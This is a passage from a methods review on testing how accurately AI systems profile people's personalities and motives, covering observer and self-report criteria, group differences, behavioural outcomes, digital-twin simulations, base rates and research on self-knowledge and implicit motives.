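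Researchers can also measure human observers against the same criterion as the AI, instead of using their ratings as the criterion. In *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the personalities of 363 people from transcripts of brief online group discussions like those employers use in assessment centres, where candidates do simulated work tasks. Its ratings correlated with the participants' own trait tests at only .07 to .20. Trained people read 100 of the same transcripts, and the average of four readers' ratings matched the tests slightly less well than the model's ratings did on most traits. This suggests that the transcripts contained too little information about personality, at least of the kind the tests measured.

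### When the AI and the observer share an impression

The evidence that other people's ratings can be more accurate than self-report mostly concerns friends, relatives and colleagues. It does not show that observers who watch a recording are also more accurate, or that AI profiles only look inaccurate because researchers compare them with self-report. An observer who watches a ten-minute video knows no more about the person's life than a model that reads the transcript. If someone talks fluently about a project they later abandoned, both may conclude that the person is conscientious.

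Hickman and colleagues' tables contain a clue that this happened. Conscientiousness should correlate more strongly with school grades than with ability test scores. In the two student samples, interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated with school grades at only .09 and .10, compared with .22 and .25 for the students' own ratings. The interviewers' ratings correlated slightly more strongly than the students' own with scores on the ACT, a college entrance test (.17 and .23, against .05 and .15). The interviewers may have mistaken articulate answers for signs of hard work. The programs followed the same cues, since they gave higher conscientiousness scores for longer answers and longer words in all three samples.

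The differences for the ACT are small enough to be due to chance. The students reported their own grades, which may have favoured their self-ratings, though they reported their own ACT scores too. Still, the results don't support the idea that a stranger's rating of conscientiousness is more accurate than the person's own.

A program can also exaggerate the impressions it learns from. Interviewers who considered someone extraverted tended to consider them conscientious too, with correlations of .21 and .27 in two of the samples. When programs trained on the remaining sample scored the same people, the two traits correlated at .51 and .61. Word count is a likely cause because it raised both scores. Such a profile might describe someone as both outgoing and hard-working mainly because they talk a lot.

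Stevenor et al. applied programs trained on interviewers' ratings of practice interviews to 107 people in high-stakes interviews. They also collected ratings from the applicants' references, who had information from outside the interview. The programs' scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' self-ratings or the references' ratings. All the scores except emotional stability also correlated strongly with how many words the applicant spoke. These results would be expected if the programs reproduced first impressions. But references have a reason to be generous when a job is at stake, so their ratings may have been inaccurate too.

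Comparisons of AI profiles with ratings by people who know the person well are scarce, especially for the language models behind today's assistants. Stevenor et al. used an older kind of program, and Wright and colleagues relied on figures from other studies for their comparison with friends and family. Hardly anyone seems to have compared a language model's profile of a user with independent ratings by the user's friends, relatives and colleagues.

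Likeability can produce agreement as well. Public figures are a good illustration, because a model and members of the public may both know little about an actor beyond whether people admire them. Suppose a model and the public rate how conscientious 100 celebrities are, and their ratings correlate at .70. Suppose also that both sets of ratings correlate at .75 with how likeable the public finds each celebrity. These figures are invented, but they show how to estimate the agreement that would remain among equally likeable celebrities. With M for the model, P for the public and L for likeability, the formula is

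remaining r = (r_MP − r_ML × r_PL) / √[(1 − r_ML²)(1 − r_PL²)]

The result is .31, less than half the original correlation. The formula may remove too much, because people might like a celebrity for being reliable. Hickman and colleagues make a similar point about interviewers, whose favourable impressions may partly reflect desirable qualities that really do occur together. The corrected figure is therefore best read alongside the original.

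### One situation or a whole life

Observer ratings and self-reports can also disagree when both are accurate. Someone who is lively in interviews and quiet everywhere else may accurately call themselves reserved on a questionnaire about their general behavior. A model's rating based on the interview transcript will match the observer's, since both are based on the same ten-minute interview.

*Multimodal personality assessment from audio, visual, and verbal features*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concludes that this is the main reason models agree better with observers. The gap between the two criteria depended on how closely the personality measure was tied to a particular context. If that is right, the higher agreement shows that the model and the observers were assessing the same thing, not that the observers know the person better.

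Observers' ratings change with the situation. In *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025), participants had a neutral interview and a stressful conversation with a client. Observers' impressions of their personalities differed significantly between the two, and the stressful conversation revealed more about neuroticism. An observer who saw only the interview might have missed how someone reacts under pressure.

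This is compatible with Connelly and Hülsheger's finding that colleagues predict job performance well for reasons other than seeing the workplace. Their raters already knew the person, and their ratings were compared with performance at work, not with a model's profile. To test the context explanation for AI profiles directly, researchers could ask interviewees to rate both how they behaved in the interview and how they behave in general. If the model's profiles matched the self-ratings of interview behavior as closely as they match observers' ratings, context would explain the gap. If they still matched observers' ratings much more closely, shared stereotypes or the interviewees' own blind spots would become more likely explanations.

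An assistant has the same limitation, since it mostly sees users when they want help. A user who seems impatient in chats may be patient with their children, and both descriptions can be accurate if the profile specifies which setting it describes.

Strangers' ratings of a person's feelings are a particularly poor substitute for the person's own. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained on observers' labels of other people's emotions. The models could not predict how calm or excited speakers said they felt, with agreement close to zero. Agreement on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was reached about .3, and rose to .6 to .8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. An assistant may therefore judge a user's mood reasonably well from a message about a divorce but badly from a question about train times.

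### Differences between groups of people

A profile can be more favourable to one group than another, and it can also be more accurate for one group than another. Researchers have mostly studied the former, by comparing average scores. Zhang and colleagues' table shows how much higher women scored than men, in standard deviations:

| Source of rating | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
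| Self | .10 | .42 |
| Observers | .31 | .48 |
| GPT-4 | .31 | .40 |
| Trained model | .44 | .68 |

The observers and GPT-4 both rated women as more extraverted than men, by equal margins that were much larger than the one in the participants' own ratings. GPT-4 read only the transcripts, so it could not have reacted to voices or faces. The women may have described livelier behaviour in their answers, or GPT-4 and the observers may share a stereotype about how sociable people talk. GPT-4's larger sex difference could also be due to chance, because it was not significantly larger than the one in self-reports.

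Women scored about 0.2 points higher than men on conscientiousness, on a five-point scale, in both the observers' ratings and the trained model's. The model still seems to exaggerate the difference because its scores were closer together, so 0.2 points moves people further up or down a ranking. An employer who shortlisted the top tenth would therefore see a bigger effect with the model's scores than with the observers'. *Beyond traditional interviews* likewise reports that its model often amplified sex differences in favour of women, and *From Tasks to Traits* lists gender-related disadvantage among the reasons not to rely on its model alone for selection.

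Rating people from transcripts instead of videos seems to reduce bias from physical attractiveness. Attractiveness correlated at .25 with observers' ratings of extraversion and at .12 with GPT-4's, about the same as with participants' own ratings. Age had little effect on ratings from any of the three sources.

A profile can be less accurate for one group than for another even when both groups have the same average score. For example, a model could give men and women equal averages but rank the women almost at random. To check for this, researchers need to calculate the correlation with the criterion separately for each group, in large samples. If the true correlations were .40 in one group and .30 in the other, a study would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hickman and colleagues' three samples together contained fewer people than that.

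These studies raise concerns about ethnicity, language and disability but offer few measurements. Hickman and colleagues note that face-analysis software tends to be less accurate for people with darker skin, and that disabilities can affect speech, movement and facial expressions, but they did not test whether either problem affected their scores. An assistant that reads typed chats uses no camera, but it may still treat long answers and long words as signs of conscientiousness. Someone writing in a second language, or using a device that makes typing slow, could then appear less conscientious than they are. In spoken conversations, speech recognition may also get some people's words wrong, and *From Tasks to Traits* found that its model's ratings depended on how much people said and how clearly they said it.

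### Choosing informants for a fair test

Informants should not have seen the material the AI used. If a user shows their sister the chats before she rates the user, she may pick up the same misleading clues. The AI's material should also exclude her own messages. Users often paste other people's emails into chats, and if the AI has read her complaints about the user's untidiness, its profile is no longer independent of her rating.

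It helps to recruit a separate group of strangers to read the chats and rate the user. Suppose the AI's orderliness scores correlate at .60 with these readers' ratings but at only .15 with the informants'. The AI is then good at reproducing the impression the chats give strangers, but its scores are a poor guide to how orderly the user seems to people who know them. If the readers' ratings also correlate at .15 with the informants', the chats probably lack the information needed to predict the informants' ratings. If the readers' ratings correlate at .40, the chats contain information that the AI has missed.

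Each user needs several informants. If they agree as closely as those in Vazire and Mehl's recorder study (.32), the combined ratings of three informants have a reliability of .59, and those of five have .70. With three informants, even a perfectly accurate profile with a reliability of .90 could correlate with their ratings at no more than about .73. Researchers who can recruit only three should report this ceiling, so that readers don't blame the profile for a low correlation caused by noisy ratings.

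Informants should come from different parts of the user's life, such as work, home and friendships. Users tend to nominate people who like them, so researchers could ask for a longer list of names and choose from it at random. They should also ask each informant how much they like the user, to check how much of the agreement liking explains. Informants' goodwill has less influence on answers about specific behaviour, such as how often the user misses a deadline, than on answers about whether the user is conscientious.

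Researchers should report the ratings from each setting separately as well as the average. If colleagues agree with the AI that the user is disorganised but relatives and friends do not, the profile should describe the user as disorganised at work.

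## Testing AI profiles on behaviour and life outcomes

Ratings by friends and strangers are opinions, and an AI profile can share their mistakes. Behaviour offers a different kind of check. If a user is disorganised, they should miss more deadlines and pay more bills late than other people, whatever anyone thinks of them. AI profiles have passed some tests of this kind, but mostly when people reported the outcomes themselves. There is much less evidence from behaviour that someone else recorded.

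### Choosing a behavioural criterion

A good behavioural criterion is independent of the sources under test. If an assistant has read a user's calendar, missed appointments in that calendar are a poor test of its profile, because the profile may already be based on them. If users report their own missed deadlines, the test favours self-report. The criterion should also represent ordinary life, since a profile is supposed to describe how someone usually behaves.

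| Criterion | Independence | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | High if a test key or a computer does the scoring | Low, because tasks are short and people know that researchers are watching |
| Phone and wearable sensing | High if the AI has not seen the same data | High for movement, sleep and calls, but sensors miss most of what people say and mean |
| Work and school records | High for attendance and exam marks, lower for supervisors' ratings, which are opinions | Long periods and real consequences, but only one setting |
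| Health records | High for deaths and blood tests, lower for diagnoses that depend on what patients tell a doctor | Many years of life, but mainly of people who seek care |

The two demands often conflict. An IQ test is independent of everyone's opinion but takes an hour in a quiet room. A phone can log behaviour for months, compared with four days of audio recordings in Vazire and Mehl's study, but the behaviour it logs may have little to do with a trait. Someone may make many calls because they are sociable or because they work in sales. *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that phone-call records correlate with personality questionnaires at roughly .3 to .4, about as strongly as Facebook activity does. At .40, the call records and questionnaires share only 16% of their variance.

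A single event is a weak test of a trait even if the record is accurate, because anyone can miss one deadline when a child is ill. The reliability formula for questionnaires also applies to counts of events. If missing one deadline correlates with missing another at only .10, a count over 20 deadlines has a reliability of .69.

### Facebook Likes

The best-known comparison of computers and people as judges of personality predates today's language models. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied the Facebook Likes (clicks that endorse a page, product or post) of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A statistical model learned which Likes went with high or low self-ratings on each trait, then predicted the self-ratings of other volunteers.

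The model's scores correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at .56, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated with the self-ratings at .49. The model would put two randomly chosen people in the same order as their self-ratings 69% of the time, and a friend would do so 66% of the time. Stanford University (2015) reported that the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, too few for the model to do better than a spouse.

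These figures measure how closely the model's and friends' judgments matched people's self-reports, though they are often cited as evidence that computers know people better than their friends do. The model had learned from thousands of other people's self-reports, while the friends had no such training and answered only ten questions each.

The tests on life outcomes are more informative. The model's trait scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did. They also predicted some outcomes, including substance use and field of study, better than self-ratings did. A model that only reproduced self-ratings should have predicted less well than the self-ratings themselves, so the Likes must have contributed information that the self-ratings lacked.

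That contribution may have come from Likes directly related to the outcomes, rather than from a better measurement of personality. Liking a political party's page reveals a person's politics, and Liking several brands of beer hints at their drinking. If such Likes correlate with openness, they become part of the model's openness score, which can then predict votes or drinking without measuring openness any better than the questionnaire. The volunteers also reported many of the outcomes themselves. This should have helped the self-ratings, which makes the model's wins more impressive, but a volunteer who hid their drinking would have distorted the outcome data used to test every judge.

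*Latent human traits in the language of social media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2018) derived new traits from patterns in people's Facebook language instead of using the questionnaire's traits. The new traits were often better than questionnaire scores at predicting income, IQ and what people liked. Training a model to reproduce Big Five self-ratings may therefore discard useful information. But a profile consists of claims about what someone is like, and a pattern of words that predicts income isn't yet such a claim.

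### Job interviews with a chatbot

Recent studies have tested language models against outcomes at work. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about how they had behaved in particular situations at work. Llama 3.1, a language model, scored the typed answers using a written guide, without training on examples. A second program scored them after training on human raters' scores.

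Both sets of scores improved on self-ratings in predicting helpful behaviour, such as showing new employees around. The statistically significant improvements added 4 to 10 percentage points to the share of variation explained. Neither set improved the prediction of job performance. Of about 120 such tests across six outcomes, 20 were significant, compared with about six expected by chance. Only one of Llama's significant results, the link between agreeableness and helpful behaviour, appeared in both samples.

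Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, including their own competence, so the improvement may only show that they described their working lives consistently to the chatbot and in the questionnaires. Their answers were also short, averaging 48 words, compared with 166 in an earlier study in which people spoke to human interviewers.

Other studies come closer to an independent criterion. Sylvara and colleagues cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which a chatbot's personality scores improved the prediction of academic performance beyond both self-ratings and a college entrance test. In Wright and colleagues' study, diary scores predicted whether people had sought mental health treatment. Hickman and colleagues' video programs predicted grades only weakly. None tested a profile that an assistant built from months of ordinary chats.

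### Simulations of individual people

Researchers can also test what a model has learned about someone by having it answer and act as that person would. They call the result a simulation or digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to complete surveys and economic games as that person. The participants did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistently they reproduced their own answers.

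A 2026 revision repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. For a subset of 200 participants, simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and political party, matched 61% of the person's answers to a social survey. Simulations given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions matched 73%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

The games used real money to measure behaviour. In one, participants divided a sum with another person. In another, they chose how much to pay into a common pot. The table gives the average error for personality scores, on a five-point scale, and for choices in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

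| Basis of the prediction | Error: Big Five | Error: games |
|---|---|---|
| The average score or choice, for everyone | .65 | .28 |
| Demographic facts | .65 | .27 |
| Interview | .57 | .28 |
| Survey answers | .49 | .29 |
| Interview and survey answers | .47 | .29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | .30 | .21 |

The richer information helped the model predict how people described themselves but not what they did with money. One reason is that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten, even after the team had removed near-duplicate questions. The interviews may have revealed less about how people would share money with strangers. The model also tended to choose whatever earned the most, which people often did not.

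The games are also an imperfect criterion, since they are brief and artificial and participants could win at most $10. The simulations had limited room to improve, because a person's own choices two weeks apart differed by .21. Still, the gap between .28 and .21 indicates that people differed in fairly stable ways that the simulations missed. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but the result for the games is hardly in the company's favour.

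A low error doesn't always mean that a model has learned about individuals. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on participants' responses, and its error on the games fell to .24. The model gave nearly everyone the same answer, which lowered the error because a common choice can be closer to most people's choices than the average is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins (2026)* reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had low errors because they stayed close to the usual answers.

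High correlations can mislead in the same way. In the 2026 revision, simulations given only demographic facts correlated with participants' Big Five scores at .73, and those given the interview and survey answers correlated at .86. These correlations compare the five scores within each person, so much of the agreement comes from predicting what people are generally like. The average profile in the earlier example of distinctive accuracy reached .74 without any information about the user.

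Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether simulations could predict how people's answers to the same question would differ. They gave a model more than 500 of each person's previous answers, then compared the simulation with the person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The simulated and real answers had an average correlation of .20, which corresponds to putting two random people in the right order 56% of the time. Simulations based only on demographic facts reached .145, or 55%. Adding the previous answers did not significantly improve how close the simulated answers were to the person's own (.748, against .746 with demographic facts alone).

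Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no version exceeded .23. The results were worse where people might want to make a good impression, because the simulations tended to give the more respectable answer. An assistant that profiles a user from flattering self-descriptions could make the same mistake. Most of the outcomes were attitudes and intentions, such as willingness to share an article, so these modest figures don't measure how well the simulations predict behaviour.

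### Predicting what a user does next

Systems that observe people's screens avoid some of these problems, because they learn from behaviour and can be tested on later behaviour. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks. An AI model turned the screenshots into short descriptions of actions, such as opening a message or scrolling through house listings. The team trained a separate predictor for each person on data from the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week.

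The predictor, LongNAP, reads a user's last 16 actions and writes a note about what they may be doing. It uses the note to search its earlier notes about the same user, then predicts the next eight actions. Another AI model scores how similar the prediction is to what the user did, from 0 to 1. A score of .5 roughly means that the main activity is right but some details or steps are wrong.

LongNAP's average score was .38, compared with .27 for the best alternative, a general-purpose model that received examples of the user's past actions. LongNAP scored at least .5 on 17% of its predictions. Shaikh and colleagues also had it make 20 predictions for each case and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 26% of predictions scored at least .5. Agreement therefore helped identify better predictions, unlike the confidence ratings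 that GPT-4o gave its own personality scores, but most of the confident predictions still scored below .5.

These results come from only 20 people, and AI models both described the actions and judged the predictions. Two of the researchers also preferred LongNAP's predictions when they compared the outputs, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the AI judge. More importantly for profiling, accurate predictions don't always require knowledge of a person's traits or motives. One participant used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, so a model could predict another survey from that habit alone.

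LongNAP's notes sometimes include broader claims, for example that a user procrastinates over writing. In a test on five users, removing the notes lowered its average score from .38 to .30, so they help it predict, but they could do so without being true. A note that a user procrastinates may lead the system to predict another visit to YouTube, and the prediction will be right even if the user is watching videos for work. Shaikh and colleagues leave the accuracy of the notes to future research.

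*Creating General User Models from Computer Use (2025)* describes a related system that writes statements about a user from screen activity and scores each one by how much evidence supports it. In one example, the user switches between a document and a video about making ice cream. The system infers that the user appears distracted and records that they periodically view ice cream recipes while writing. Later screenshots could confirm the habit but not the distraction, since the user might be writing about ice cream.

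### How much a profile adds to self-report

An AI profile can predict an outcome and still be redundant, if it contains only what a questionnaire would have revealed. Researchers therefore measure its incremental validity over self-report. With two predictors, the share of variation they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose self-report correlates at .20 with the number of deadlines people meet, the AI profile at .25, and the two with each other at .45. Then

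R² = (.040 + .0625 − .045) / (1 − .2025) = .072

Self-report alone explains 4% of the variation (.20² = .040), and adding the profile raises this to 7.2%. The combined prediction would put two random people in the right order 59% of the time, compared with 56% for self-report alone. That improvement could be useful to an organisation that makes thousands of decisions, but it would hardly change what anyone should believe about one user.

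How much the profile adds to self-report depends as much on its correlation with self-report as on its correlation with the outcome. If the profile correlated with the outcome at only .09 (.20 × .45), it would add nothing, because we would expect that correlation if the profile predicted deadlines only through what it shares with self-report.

An AI profile can also improve prediction because the questionnaire was poor. If the self-report in the example used two items per trait, with a reliability of .46, lengthening it to ten similar items per trait would raise its reliability to .81 and its correlation with the outcome from .20 to about .27, as high as the two-item questionnaire and the AI profile combined. The AI may therefore have added a second measurement of what the person already knew, instead of something the person had missed. A test for blind spots should compare the profile with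 a long questionnaire.

Small studies are also likely to miss increments of this size. A study would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increment in the example. With 88 people, the working sample in the chatbot study, the chance is about 40%. Increments that reach significance in a sample that small will also tend to be overestimates.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

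A profile that predicts fairly well can still be wrong about most of the people it singles out. Suppose 2% of employees lose their jobs for misconduct in a given year. An AI profile flags 70% of those who will and 10% of those who won't. Among 10,000 employees:

| | Will lose their job | Won't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

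Only 140 of the 1,120 flagged employees, or one in eight, will lose their job for misconduct. The other 980 are false alarms. The profile is correct for 90% of employees overall, but predicting that nobody would lose their job would be correct for 98%.

The flag is still informative, because flagged employees have a 12.5% risk, compared with 2% for employees overall. That might justify offering everyone flagged some extra training, but not treating each of them as a likely offender. If 20% of employees had the outcome, the same profile would be right about 64% of the people it flagged. A company that reports how many cases its profile catches should therefore also report how common the outcome is and how many people the profile flags by mistake.

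### What a prediction says about the trait

Most life outcomes have many causes, so even a perfectly accurate profile would predict them imperfectly. Grades depend on ability, teaching, health and money as well as conscientiousness. A correlation of .25 with grades could come from an excellent measure of conscientiousness or from a mediocre one. Researchers can learn more by testing whether the profile predicts grades as well as other measures of conscientiousness do, such as informants' ratings, than by comparing its correlation with 1.

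A correct prediction doesn't confirm that the person has the inferred trait. An assistant might describe a user as disorganised and correctly predict that they will miss deadlines, when they actually miss them because they work two jobs. The chats may have mentioned night shifts, whose effects the assistant mistook for a trait. The prediction would then fail once the user left the second job, whereas one based on a lasting trait should continue to hold.

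Researchers can partly separate these explanations by checking whether each score predicts the outcomes it should. For example, a score for orderliness should predict late bills better than a score for kindness does. Sylvara and colleagues' results do badly on this test. Among the working adults, the trained program's scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness all improved predictions of helpful behaviour by similar amounts. Different traits scored by the same method also tended to correlate more strongly than the same trait scored by different methods. The three scores may therefore reflect one general impression that the person is a good employee.

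### Designing a fair test

A fair test fixes the profile before the outcome happens. Suppose researchers recruit 500 users who agree to share their chats and, separately, their payment records. On 1 January an AI system profiles each user from the chats, and the researchers store the profiles where nobody can change them. They also write down which score should predict which outcome, for example that users who score low on orderliness will pay more bills late over the next six months. The payment records come from the users' banks, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion.

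Nobody who can affect the outcome should see the profile. If a manager learns that an assistant profiled an employee as disorganised, the manager may give that employee less important work and a worse review, and these outcomes would seem to confirm the profile that helped cause them. Users should not see their own profiles until the six months are over either, because some might respond by setting up automatic payments.

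The researchers should then compare the profile with simple alternatives. They should at least include age and sex, because an assistant can often guess these from chats and they may predict late payment without insight into the person. A long questionnaire shows what users could have reported about themselves. Past behaviour is usually the strongest alternative. Suppose late payments in the previous six months correlate at .50 with late payments in the next six, and the AI profile correlates at .25 with future late payments and .40 with past ones. By the formula above, past behaviour alone explains 25% of the variation in future late payments, and adding the profile raises the figure to only 25.3%.

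A bank that already has the payment records would gain almost nothing from such a profile, but the profile might still be accurate. If disorganisation caused the late payments in both periods, the earlier payments already contain much of what an accurate profile could reveal. Comparing a profile with past behaviour therefore tests whether it is useful to someone who has the records. Comparing it with self-report and informants is a better test of whether it describes the user correctly. Researchers can test the description more broadly by choosing outcomes that the chats and the earlier records don't cover, such as missed medical appointments or overdue library books. A generally disorganised person should have more of these too, while someone who was only short of money might pay bills late but still turn up on time.

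## Checking claims about motives

The assistant in the opening example also claims that much of the user's behaviour is motivated by status, which is harder to test against records than the claim that the user is disorganised. A person who takes on a prominent project at work may want recognition, enjoy the work or need the bonus, and the company's records would look the same in each case.

Other people's ratings are also less useful for checking motives. Motives are hard to observe, which favours the person's own account under Vazire's model, but many also attract praise or blame, which favours other people's accounts. The model therefore doesn't clearly favour either.

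In *Motive Perception at First Impressions* (2023), Bassler, Dufner and Denissen filmed 119 people in a casual conversation with an experimenter and showed the videos, most of them under five minutes long, to 30 strangers. These observers rated how much each person wanted achievement, affiliation (good relationships with others) and power (influence over others). Their ratings of all three motives were related to what the people said about themselves. Only the ratings of achievement and affiliation were also related to indirect measures, which do not ask people about their motives. Power is the closest of the three to wanting status, so an observer who agrees with a user about how much the user wants status may only have noticed how the user presents themselves.

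### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements and choices. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they looked from left to right and waited until the end to choose. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

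Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out their reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. Another of their experiments, in which students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, supports this explanation. Some students read the scene without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the scene more moving. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same, so the readers' reports were no better than the guesses of people who had not read it.

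Checking an AI's claim about a motive against the person's own explanation can mislead, because both may rely on the same general ideas about behaviour. Language models learn from what people write, including their explanations of behaviour, so the model, the user and the user's friends could all agree on a plausible reason that is wrong.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had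 noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so not all of the explanations were invented. The effect also occurs with food and drink. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, participants detected no more than half.

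### When people report their reasons correctly

These experiments do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The people who examined the stockings were wrong about one influence on their choice, but they knew they were trying to find the best pair. A claim that someone wants status is about a goal of this kind. Choosing between two unfamiliar faces also matters much less than choosing a career, and people may remember their reasons better when they have thought about a decision for months.

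Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that several experiments in this line of research used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear evidence that participants did know what had influenced them.

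Both sides accept that people sometimes report their reasons correctly. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing people would expect to have that effect. For example, someone who leaves a job after a 30% pay cut can probably say why. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people might do better if researchers warned them to pay attention and questioned them during the decision instead of afterwards. The user's denial should therefore count for more if they wrote down their reasons when they took on the project than if they explain them a year later, after the assistant has accused them of seeking status. Even then, people can withhold a motive they know about.

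### Explicit and implicit motives

Some psychologists believe that people have two sets of motives. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished explicit motives, which people attribute to themselves, from implicit ones. Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit Motives*, describe implicit motives as lasting, unconscious tendencies to find certain experiences rewarding. A woman with a strong implicit power motive gets pleasure from having an effect on other people, whether or not she thinks she wants power.

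Researchers usually measure explicit motives with questionnaires and implicit ones with the Picture Story Exercise. People see four to eight pictures of social situations, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and write a short story about each. Trained coders then look for signs of each motive in the stories. A story in which the captain persuades the passenger to change his plans would count towards power, while one in which the two are old friends delighted to meet again would count towards affiliation.

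The coding rules come from experiments. The psychologist David Winter, for example, developed the rules for power by having some people listen to charismatic speeches and others to neutral travel reports before they wrote their stories. He counted themes that were more common after the speeches as signs of the power motive. Researchers then applied the rules to stories by people whose motives nobody had tried to arouse, and treated a high score as a sign of a strong lasting motive.

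Story scores and questionnaire scores hardly agree, though they should if both methods measured the same motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples totaling 6,151 people. The average correlation was .13 overall and .04 for power, and the power figure was not reliably different from zero. At .13, the two methods would put two random people in the same order 54% of the time. Köllner and Schultheiss had expected the lowest correlation for power because people may be reluctant to admit to wanting it.

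Picture stories and motive questionnaires may give different scores because their content differs so much. To test this, Schultheiss and colleagues wrote a questionnaire about the same pictures, with items that matched the categories used to code the stories. Its scores still did not reliably agree with the story scores, though they did agree with scores from an ordinary motive questionnaire.

A low correlation between story scores and self-report could mean that people don't know their own motives, or that the stories don't measure motives. Testing whether each score predicts behaviour can help to decide between these explanations. Schultheiss and Köllner, who use the story method in their own research, describe several studies in which the two scores predicted different things. In a 1989 study by Biernat, people with a strong implicit achievement motive, as scored from their stories, did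 better at arithmetic but were no more likely to volunteer to lead a group, while questionnaire scores predicted volunteering but not arithmetic performance. Hagemeyer and colleagues (2016) filmed people in conversation and found that the implicit affiliation motive predicted nonverbal behaviour such as smiling, while the explicit, self-reported motive predicted what people said about themselves. Other studies link the implicit power motive to promotion into senior management.

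The pattern has exceptions, and Schultheiss and Köllner call it too coarse to apply everywhere. But it means an AI profile should specify which kind of motive it describes. A user may be right that status is not among their goals even if the assistant is also right that they are visibly pleased whenever someone praises them.

### Doubts about the reliability of picture stories

The main criticism of picture stories is that the scores are unstable. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, scores from two sessions correlate at .71 after a day, .52 after a month and .37 after a year. Bassler and colleagues gave the same people picture-story and questionnaire measures twice, about 14 months apart. Scores from the two occasions correlated at .33 to .42 for the stories and .57 to .83 for the questionnaires. With a correlation of .37 after a year, two people picked at random would keep the same order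 only 62% of the time, which is too little for a confident statement about one person.

Scores also differ from picture to picture, so a person who writes about power in one story may not do so in the next. Defenders of the method have two explanations. One is that expressing a motive satisfies it for a while, as eating reduces hunger, but the evidence for this is mixed. The other is that each picture represents a kind of situation, and people's motives depend on the situation. This is supported by the finding that people's patterns of response to the individual pictures remained moderately stable over two weeks and, in two larger samples, over 18 months.

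The second explanation is plausible, but it limits what we can learn from a single overall score. For example, "wants power" is a poor description of someone who seeks influence at work but not at home.

The stories' instability does not explain their low agreement with questionnaires. If the stories had a reliability of only .37, the questionnaire had one of .80, and both measured the same motive, they would still correlate at about √(.37 × .80) = .54, far above the observed .13.

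### Automated coding

Coding stories by hand takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. Early programs counted particular words and did poorly, because the same word can express different motives or none. Newer programs use language models trained on sentences that people had already coded.

In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained models to code motives using 85,028 sentences and tested them on stories by other people. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which resembles r but also falls if one coder gives higher scores than the other. The models agreed with the human coders at .85 for achievement, .87 for power and .89 for affiliation. In earlier studies listed in the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*, individual human coders agreed with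 one another at .75 to .82 on average, depending on the motive.

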